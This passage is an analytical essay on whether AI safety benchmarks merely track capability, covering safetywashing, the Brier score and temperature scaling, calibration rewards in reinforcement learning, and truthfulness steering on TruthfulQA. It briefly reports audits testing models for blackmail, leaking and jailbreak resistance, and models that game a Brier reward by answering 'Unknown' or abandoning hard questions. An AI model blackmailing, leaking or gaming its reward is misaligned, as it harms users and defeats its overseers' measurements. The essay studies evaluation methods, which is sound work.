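A correlation below 0.40 doesn't always mean that a metric is unrelated to capability. WMDP scores follow capability as closely as TruthfulQA scores do, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues class WMDP as not prone to safetywashing because making a model larger doesn't improve its score. That rule is sensible for spotting one kind of abuse, but it depends on the sign of the correlation, so a metric can pass even when capability explains most of the differences in models' scores.

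The correlations are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With 26 models, Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives a rough 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA's 0.81, and about 0.01 to 0.68 for a correlation exactly at the 0.40 threshold. The true intervals are probably wider, because this method treats the models as independent and several are siblings, such as the Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The classifications at the table's extremes are reliable, but the data can't reliably separate the "low" 0.33 for Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, from the 0.46 for AdvGLUE++, a test with altered wording.

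Comparing the study's two published versions confirms this. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used 24 base and 22 chat models, and the component accounted for 72% and 71% of the variance, respectively. Ren and colleagues report nearly the same correlation for ETHICS in both versions, 0.80 in the proceedings and 0.82 in the longer one. But the correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions is 0.29 in the proceedings and −0.37 in the longer version. The models differ between the versions, and the scoring may too.

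The proceedings version of the study uses GPQA as one of the fourteen benchmarks behind its capability score, while the longer version treats it as a safety metric that correlates strongly with capability. Both choices are defensible, since GPQA consists of hard science questions and its creators hoped people would use it in experiments on supervising AI. Whether a test counts as a safety metric therefore depends on how people decide to use it.

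### Safetywashing, and a stronger conclusion

Ren and colleagues' best-supported claim is that if a metric follows capability across models, a developer can raise it by training a larger model and then present that model as progress on safety. They describe three ways this happens. A safety team or a famous safety researcher releases some work, and everyone assumes it is about safety. A company under public pressure reports correlated metrics to look responsible. A researcher describes capabilities work as safety work to please a grantmaker.

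They also conclude that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers should leave it to the rest of the field and work on problems that will remain. They base this on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing compute end up replacing methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. adamk and colleagues add that this is urgent because, if AI systems come to do most AI research, there may be little compute for safety, and using it on goals that amount to more intelligence would be a waste.

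These two conclusions are less compatible than they seem. A high correlation may mean that the benchmark measures capability instead of safety, in which case the safety problem remains and needs a better test. Or it may mean that the benchmark does measure safety and that more capable models are safer in this respect, in which case the problem is shrinking. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases. Ren and colleagues partly address this by limiting their advice to a benchmark "which meaningfully captures a desired safety property", and adamk and colleagues concede in a footnote that a highly correlated benchmark might fail to capture the property. But deciding whether a benchmark captures a property requires the kind of conceptual argument that the team distrusts. The benchmarks are also fairly narrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 170 of 210 safety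 benchmarks test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, so a rising score may leave other failures untouched.

Neither conclusion shows what a given technique does to a given model. A reader could easily take the table to mean that research using a highly correlated metric is capabilities research, and in places Ren and colleagues come close to saying so. The clearest case is their discussion of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. After reporting the correlations for GPQA and QuALITY, they write that, "consequently", many methods developed with such datasets tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

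The correlation can't support that "consequently", because it compares finished models, and the team didn't take a model and add an oversight method to it. As separate evidence, they say that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe step-by-step feedback that improves performance in mathematics, and they cite two papers on mathematical training. This is relevant, and they may be right about many of the methods, but it is evidence about what particular researchers built, and it would be just as strong if GPQA's correlation were 0.2.

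Ren and colleagues reason differently about calibration. The Brier score has the highest correlation of any safety metric in the study, at 0.96, yet they accept that it may effectively isolate calibration when a researcher uses it to compare techniques on a single model. They object only to using it across models, where it mostly reflects accuracy. If a correlation of 0.96 doesn't count against a calibration technique, then 0.78 can't by itself count against an oversight technique.

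People use the word "safetywashing" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. One, modelled on greenwashing, refers to organisations advertising safety work for the sake of their image. The other refers to developers presenting benchmarks as safety metrics when they mostly track capability. TruthfulQA may be an example of the second, but that wouldn't mean that every paper using it is a public relations exercise or proposes a technique that makes models more capable.

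Safety researchers also disagree about whether "safetywashing" implies intent. Some hear it as an accusation of bad faith and would rather call the work mistaken. Others reply that most greenwashing involves rationalisation, not a plan to deceive, and that the commercial incentives at AI companies make the suspicion reasonable. Ren and colleagues don't require intent, writing that people can exploit the ambiguity of "AI safety" intentionally or not. Their usage is consistent, but the word still both describes a measurement problem and blames someone for it, and only the measurement matters for judging a technique.

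### Newer models and steeper slopes

The objection that newer models have had more safety work came from shash42, a commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues. It's easy to see how this could produce a correlation on its own. Add a term to the simple model of a safety score from the first section:

S = αC + γW + v

W is the amount of safety work that went into a model, γ is how much each unit of it helps, and v is everything else. Suppose α is zero, so capability does not affect safety, and developers put one unit of safety work into their weakest model, two into the next weakest, and so on up to five for the strongest. If v varies little, S rises with C across the five models and ρ is 1. Yet scaling up a model without adding safety work would not improve its safety.

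shash42 pointed out that this can work in the other direction too. If developers start removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP will begin to correlate positively with capability. And a researcher who wanted a low correlation could get one by choosing more models with safety interventions.

Besides granting that the correlations don't show causation, adamk said that the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family. The study's separate analysis of base models helps here, because base models haven't had the fine-tuning that makes chat models polite and cautious. Among base models, Ren and colleagues still found correlations of 0.70 for TruthfulQA, 0.64 for MT-Bench and −0.66 for the sycophancy metric, so safety fine-tuning can't fully explain those three. Part of the objection remains, because newer base models may still differ from older ones in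 how their developers filtered the training text.

The objection is stronger for refusals. In the proceedings version, Ren and colleagues sent models openly harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models assist with harm. More capable base models were more likely to comply, with a correlation of −0.51 between capability and safety. The correlation was 0.08 among chat models. The training that turns base models into chat models changed the relationship here.

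Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about something the study mentions but doesn't define. Ren and colleagues say in a figure that a benchmark invites safetywashing if it has a high correlation and a high slope, but their methods section leaves slope out. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, the slope of the regression line is

slope = r × (standard deviation of S) / (standard deviation of C)

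nostalgebraist argued that once the correlation is known, the slope adds only how much the benchmark score varies between models, and that reporting this variation directly would be clearer. Another option is to report the slope alone, since the worry is that a metric rises a lot when capability does. adamk said the team hadn't thought closely about the choice and agreed that variation was the more natural description. He added that if scores hardly differ between models, a targeted technique will usually produce a gain clearly larger than any that scaling could, even if the correlation is high.

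The slope is also more useful than the rank correlation for judging a technique. Suppose a safety score rises by 2 points for each point of capability across existing models, and a technique adds 1 point of capability and 6 points of safety. The trend accounts for 2 of the 6 points, and the other 4 are an improvement beyond the trend. A rank correlation can't be used for this calculation because it ignores the size of the rise.

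### Why the authors distrust holding the model constant

Researchers could avoid comparing different models by testing techniques on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would last. They say such norms have been weak in the past. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted to metrics that didn't. Anomaly detection researchers commonly hold the model constant, but the team expects strong pressure to break the norm wherever a metric that correlates with capabilities becomes popular, because using a better model is the easiest way to raise the score.

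Ren and colleagues give BBQ as an example of a broken norm. Its creators included the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, not as a measure of bias, yet Google DeepMind reported accuracy on them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error, which is essentially the Brier score without the part that reflects accuracy.

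This is a good argument about incentives on a leaderboard, where anyone can submit any model, but not against comparing a model with and without a technique. That comparison remains the only direct way to find ΔC, and a metric with a low correlation can't replace it. A technique might improve RMS calibration error and also make the model better at maths, and the metric wouldn't show the gain in maths. Holding the starting model constant and reporting only the safety score isn't enough either, since a technique that involves further training may also add capability.

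### Techniques that tie safety to scale

Although Ren and colleagues warn against safety metrics that correlate with capabilities, they say that researchers should judge a safety technique partly by how far it ties safety performance to scale. They argue that once a widely used robustness technique has made robustness rise with capability, researchers can turn to something else. In the proceedings version, they give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They credit it with making toxic output fall as models grow, which had been hard to achieve with basic pretraining.

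Suppose five models of increasing capability score 40, 41, 39, 41 and 40 on a safety test, so there is practically no correlation between score and capability. A technique then adds 2 points to the weakest model, 4 to the next, and so on up to 10 for the strongest, perhaps because larger models learn more from the same training examples. The scores become 42, 45, 45, 49 and 50, which rise with capability apart from one tie. The technique changed no model's capabilities, but anyone who computed the correlation afterwards would class the test as one that invites safetywashing.

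So a high correlation may be a result of successful safety work. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether scaling by itself improves scores on a test or a good technique works better in larger models. The advice to prefer uncorrelated metrics is compatible with the advice to build techniques that produce correlations, but only if one considers when the correlation is measured. A low correlation marks a problem worth working on, and a higher one later may be a sign that the work succeeded. adamk and colleagues expect such changes. TruthfulQA correlated less with scale among weaker models than it does now, and they think sycophancy may also become more correlated.

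The abstract in the proceedings presents the study as a lens for both "novel safety benchmarks and novel safety methods". The study comes closest to analysing methods in a passage on how safety techniques can alter capability correlations, but there Ren and colleagues compare classes of model. They calculate each benchmark's correlation separately among base models and chat models, and treat a difference as the effect of the training that chat models receive. For many of the robustness tests, the correlation was higher, or less negative, among chat models. adamk later wrote that the differences between the two classes were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected.

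Comparing classes of models helps show how a whole style of training behaves as models grow, but it doesn't measure a technique's effect on capabilities. Chat models differ from base models in several ways at once, including training on instructions that has little to do with safety. A correlation within a class also doesn't reflect any gain that all the models in the class share. If fine-tuning made every chat model equally more capable and left their order unchanged, the correlations wouldn't change.

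### What the 2026 audits found

Later researchers have tested how far such correlations hold with other models and benchmarks. In the smallest of these studies, *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) set out to estimate the association between capability and resistance to 100 repeated attacks from public evidence on ten models. The interval was so wide that they call the result statistically indeterminate, and they present the analysis only as an illustration. Their capability scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.92, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation, and 13 of the 70 figures in their table are estimates.

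Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from nine developers, using each benchmark's official code, and measured capability themselves with 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The most striking result is that the correlation between specificity on R-Judge and MMLU fell from 0.85 on their first nine models to 0.16 on twenty. For a correlation of 0.85 over nine models, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.97. Since 0.16 is far outside that range, chance in a random draw of models probably doesn't explain the drop, and it's more likely that the first nine models were not typical. Wang and colleagues also replaced developers' published MMLU scores with their own measurements, which may account for some of the change.

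Another correlation vanished in the same way. Over seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but over eighteen models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer at a time from the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39. The 2024 study, with 26 chat models, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

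The choice of score mattered as well. R-Judge's headline score, called F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU over the same twenty models, far above the figure for specificity. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although every one of them distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Any claim that R-Judge correlates with capability therefore needs to specify which score it uses.

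The way a benchmark is scored can also make a weak model look safe. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that labelled only 4% of harmless R-Judge records correctly, scored as the safest of the eighteen models. It may have scored well partly because it could not complete the tasks. On such a benchmark, a technique that made agents more competent could lower their safety scores without making them more willing to do harm.

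The audit also bears on shash42's objection. Wang and colleagues tested about 40 models for blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios and for resistance to jailbreaks. Across all the models, capability had a correlation of −0.16 with good behaviour in the scenarios and 0.34 with resistance to jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 and 0.26, respectively. After the researchers adjusted for capability, the developer still made a considerable difference, with an effect size of 0.34 for the scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1, as one would expect if developers' choices matter a good deal and capability alone determines little.

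Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and reasoning, not the skill with tools that an agent needs, so a safety benchmark that correlates weakly with them may still be connected to other kinds of capabilities.

The broadest re-examination supports more of the 2024 results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They used a method from the social sciences, based on the idea that tests of the same concept should agree more than tests of different concepts. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable or saturated scores, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour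 correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The pattern held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones, which makes it less likely that the 2024 results were specific to the models available at the time.

They also retested BBQ, and accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The reason is that a model can get a BBQ question wrong because it reads carelessly, as well as because it holds a stereotype. For example, one passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. Desai and colleagues note that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so the norm that Ren and colleagues saw broken in 2024 is still being broken.

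Unlike the 2024 study, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation and use only its size to decide which concept a benchmark belongs with. By that standard WMDP, which the 2024 study cleared, would count as closely tied to capability. The 2024 rule tests whether a developer can raise the score by scaling, while the 2026 rule tests whether the score carries information beyond capability. A metric can be hard to raise by scaling and still give a researcher little information that a capability score wouldn't.

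Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmarks where another model grades free-form answers tended to group together, and a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with free-form tests of refusal. Some of the correlation between a multiple-choice safety test and a multiple-choice capability test may therefore come from skill at multiple choice. A technique that improved only that skill would raise both scores, and a researcher using similar tests to measure its effect on capability would overestimate the gain.

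## Calibration: a metric that tracks accuracy and a technique that cannot change it

The Brier score closely tracks capability across models, but one line of algebra shows that the standard technique for improving it does not change a model's accuracy.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

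P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network can't tell whether there is an obstacle ahead. That only works if the network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

### The Brier score and its two parts

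The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take all the questions that a model answers with confidence c, and let a be the share it gets right. The difference is 1 − c on the right answers and c on the wrong ones, so the average squared difference is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

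The first part, (a − c)², is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second part, a(1 − a), is the refinement term, which doesn't depend on c. Averaging the sum of the two parts over all confidence levels gives the model's Brier score. The RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the square root of the averaged calibration term, so it leaves out refinement.

Ren and colleagues compute the Brier score over every answer option, not just the chosen one, but they still use this split into calibration and refinement to explain their results. The contrast among chat models (0.955 for the Brier score, 0.201 for RMS calibration error) also holds among image classifiers, where the correlations with ImageNet accuracy were 0.985 and 0.152. More accurate models have a smaller refinement term, which dominates the Brier score when the models differ a lot in accuracy.

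Enlarging a model can worsen its calibration. When Guo and colleagues made an image classifier deeper or wider, its calibration error grew substantially, although extra depth and width can help a classifier make fewer mistakes.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a number for each possible answer, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before this step:

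pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the answers, and a T below 1 concentrates it on the most likely one. Developers choose the T that gives the right answers the highest overall probability on labelled examples kept out of training. Finding it took Guo and colleagues a fraction of a second.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order. The top-ranked answer stays the same, so the model gets the same questions right and wrong as before. In the notation of the first section, ΔC is zero on any benchmark that scores only the top-ranked answer, including benchmarks nobody has run. An ablation could show this only for the benchmarks that were run.

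Suppose a model answers questions with two options, gets 80% right and is always 99% confident. A confidence of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the two logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3.3 shrinks the gap to about 1.4, which lowers the confidence to 80%. A larger model gets 95% right and is also always 99% confident.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
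|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 80% | 99% | 0.0361 | 0.1600 | 0.1961 |
| Smaller model, rescaled | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Larger model | 95% | 99% | 0.0016 | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |

The two versions of the smaller model have the same accuracy, so the whole 0.0361 improvement in Brier score comes from better calibration.

The Brier score is a misleading measure of calibration when comparing different models. The larger model scores far better than the rescaled smaller one, although the smaller one is now perfectly calibrated and the larger one is overconfident by four points. Switching from the original smaller model to the larger one improves the score by 0.147, roughly three quarters of which comes from the refinement term. Calibrating the smaller model perfectly improves the score only about a quarter as much.

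### Why calibration error is not enough either

RMS calibration error is sensible for ranking models. Ren and colleagues also recommend it for comparing techniques on one model, but a technique can lower this error while making the model's confidence useless. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports calibration error but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because a predictor that always states the average accuracy has zero error after calibration.

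For example, suppose a model is 100% confident on half of its answers and gets all of those right. On the other half it is 70% confident and gets 60% right. Its RMS calibration error is about 0.07 and its Brier score is 0.125. If we replace every confidence with 80%, the model's overall accuracy, the calibration error falls to zero and accuracy stays the same. But the Brier score worsens to 0.16, because the confidences no longer distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones. So within one model the Brier score is more informative than calibration error, as long as researchers report accuracy next to it.

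### Other ways to adjust a finished model

Several other methods adjust a finished model's probabilities without retraining it, but not all of them preserve accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared them using expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. These are their results for a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

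| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% |

Histogram binning groups similar probabilities and replaces each one with the share of cases in its group that were correct. With many classes, it does this for each class separately, which can change the predicted class. On ImageNet, it reduced one classifier's calibration error from 6.28% to 4.52% but raised its error rate from 22.57% to 48.32%.

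Matrix scaling multiplies the logits z by a matrix W and adds a vector b. With 100 classes, W has 10,000 entries, and fitting them to a small set of examples made both calibration and accuracy worse. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only method of the form Wz + b that never changes the model's top-ranked answer.

The same guarantee holds for a language model choosing between fixed answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) had language models judge whether one thing directly causes another, then rescaled their saved logits for "Yes" and "No". Higher temperatures reduced the calibration error and Brier score of Gemma-31B, which had been overconfident, without changing any verdict. Qwen2.5-72B was better calibrated to begin with and changed less. Rescaling couldn't correct a verdict when the model had given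 the wrong answer the higher logit.

The guarantee doesn't cover the more common use of temperature in language models, which is to control how randomly a model picks each token. A higher temperature keeps the ranking of tokens at each step but makes the model pick low-ranked tokens more often. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the share of valid outputs from most models held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed beyond it. Temperature is guaranteed to preserve accuracy only if it changes the confidence a system reports and not its choice of answer.

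### Retraining a model to be calibrated

In temperature scaling, a temperature fitted to one kind of question often doesn't suit another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, give this as their reason for fine-tuning the model itself. They train it to spread its probability more widely, since training on human preferences often leaves models overconfident. They warn that this goal alone could damage the model's performance, so they also train it to keep predicting the right answers. They expect that a model with comparable performance and better-calibrated confidence exists. That is plausible, but changing the parameters can change the order of the logits, so researchers have to measure accuracy.

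Another approach is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high reward. Here, the model also writes down its confidence. Rewarding only a good Brier score, the obvious choice for calibration, fails badly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. It got 0.03% of easy problems right on BigMath, a set of maths problems, compared with 95.4% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

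The refinement term, a(1 − a), explains the collapse because it is zero both for a model that is always right and for one that is always wrong. A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence therefore has a perfect Brier score, and some models in the experiment ended up doing this.

Adding one point for each correct answer repairs the incentive. If a model has a chance a of being right and states its confidence accurately, its expected reward is

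a − a(1 − a) = a²

which always increases with a. But if the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is a − 2a(1 − a) = a(2a − 1), which is negative when a is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues saw this on a reading test from which they had removed some of the source passages. With double weight, accuracy on hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for the model trained only on correctness. With single weight it was 20.3%.

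However, one of their other rewards lowered accuracy, even though they prove it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly. Accuracy on the easy problems of another maths dataset was 33.1% with this reward and 53.1% with a reward for correctness alone.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had introduced the single-weight reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, calling it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

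| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR's apparent effect on accuracy depends heavily on the comparison. It raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 22.4 points over the base model, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 23.3, so the calibration reward itself lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets, the reward raised accuracy by 2.3 points. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on maths and 1.6 elsewhere. These effects are small and vary in sign, whereas calibration improved greatly nearly everywhere.

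A variant reduced accuracy much more. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty, then applied RLCR. The resulting model had the best calibration of all the maths-trained models, but its accuracy outside maths fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect the initial fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

The loss of accuracy can also depend on when training stops. In an RLCR experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then declined while the Brier score kept improving. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also adds a Brier term to a reward for correctness, aims to improve calibration without "substantially" sacrificing accuracy, a more modest goal than temperature scaling's guarantee that accuracy will not change.

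Better calibration can also raise the performance of a larger system. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a majority vote on average over seven datasets. An ablation that scores one answer per question would miss this gain. The same could happen with temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues point out that good probabilities help when a network is one part of a larger system, for example when speech recognition software combines the network's output with a language model. Temperature scaling can change the combined system's answer even though it can't change which answer the network ranks first.

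## Truthfulness: editing a model's activations to raise a scale-driven score

Activation steering alters the numbers a language model computes while it answers. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which answer the model ranks first, so researchers have to measure what else it changes. They often test it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. Across the chat models in the 2024 study, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score had a correlation of 0.81 with capability.

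### The TruthfulQA questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One concerns what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. (They thought it was round.)

The test has two main versions. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and a judge, usually another language model, marks whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. In MC1, the multiple-choice version, each question has one right answer and four or five wrong ones, and the model's choice is the option it assigns the highest probability.

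In 2022 the best model answered 58% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. Lin and colleagues suggested that scaling alone was less promising than fine-tuning for improving truthfulness. The trend later reversed, and in 2024 Ren and colleagues wrote that TruthfulQA performance in chat models "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy".

### Finding a direction and adding it

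Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If true and false statements tend to fall in different parts of that space, there is a direction that leads from the false ones to the true ones. Shifting the activations in that direction may make the model's answers more truthful.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for such directions in attention heads, the components of a layer that gather information from other tokens. They ran 5,918 pairs of TruthfulQA questions and answers through LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and recorded each head's activations at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only that head's activations to separate true answers from false ones. Probes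 for many heads did no better than chance, but the best one was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs.

They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, the direction θ points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Whenever the model produces a token, the intervention changes the head's activation x to

x′ = x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ and α sets the strength. Since the added vector never changes, a developer can write it permanently into the model's parameters, and it then costs nothing at run time.

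Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found directions without using TruthfulQA's answers. They ran ordinary instruction-following examples through a model with a request for a truthful answer and again with a request for an untruthful one, then compared the activations. They used the differences in three ways:

- A reading vector is a single direction, the first principal component of many such differences.
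- A contrast vector is the difference for the question at hand, which the system recomputes as the model answers. This takes more than three times the usual computation.
- LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) trains a small add-on that moves the model's activations towards the truthful side, with almost no extra cost afterwards.

### Gains and side effects

The table gives the main results before and after inference-time intervention. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

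| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 25.7% → 25.9% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The intervention's large gains are on the generation version. The multiple-choice score, the one that tracked capability in 2024, rose by 0.2 to 5.6 points. On LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention, scoring 49.5% on the main measure and 32.5% on multiple choice.

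The intervention made answers less helpful. For Vicuna, the share of informative answers (the first column divided by the second) fell from about 93% to 84%. As Li and colleagues increased α, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the main score rose and then fell.

Editing the activations also made the models worse at predicting text. Li and colleagues describe the increase in cross-entropy as relatively low. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It rose from about 8.7 to 11.9 for LLaMA-7B and from about 14 to 29 for Vicuna.

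Scores on knowledge tests, however, improved. With the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. In tests of choosing a true answer over a plausible false one, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The capability effect ΔC is therefore positive on MMLU and negative on text prediction, so reporting only one of them would be misleading.

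Zou and colleagues' methods raised MC1 accuracy itself by much more.

| Llama-2 chat model | No change | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored close to GPT-4, which is far larger, so a score that rises with scale can be raised without scaling up the model. However, accuracy on standard question-answering benchmarks also rose during LoRRA training, so the technique had some effect on measured capabilities. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to reduce immoral behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, the text-game benchmark from the 2024 study. The 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while its average game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4.

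Later work found that side effects depend heavily on the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points because it also altered activations on text that needed no correction. Another method stayed within about three points of the original model's score. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) similarly criticizes inference-time intervention for applying the same strength to every answer, which can spoil answers that were already correct.

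*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent method that raised the generation score and changed scores on a set of general benchmarks only slightly. But the researchers drew both the examples for finding the direction and the test questions from a pool of 81 questions. With fewer than 81 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of more than 5.5 percentage points.

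*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the broadest comparison, used 15 metrics and found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting without larger side effects.

### Honesty, knowledge or wording

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. They argue that low TruthfulQA scores are largely a failure of honesty, because a classifier reading the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model picked the right answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the model's own probabilities. Li and colleagues reported that probes were about 40 points more accurate than written answers in LLaMA-7B, though that comparison favors the probes, which would be right about half the time by guessing.

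The gap can arise without anything like lying. A model trained to predict web text may assign a high probability to a popular myth because the myth is common, and MC1 counts this as the model's answer. When Zou and colleagues instead had the 70-billion-parameter model rate each answer's truthfulness in words, its score rose from 29.9% to 59.2% with no change to the model, closing nearly three quarters of the gap. The same method added only 1.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, although its activations gave 58.9%. These results fit the view that the models had knowledge that the standard scoring missed. Steering may then recover some of it, which would also explain the gain on MMLU. Recovering this knowledge is useful and makes the model more capable for any purpose, but it doesn't show that the model has become more honest.

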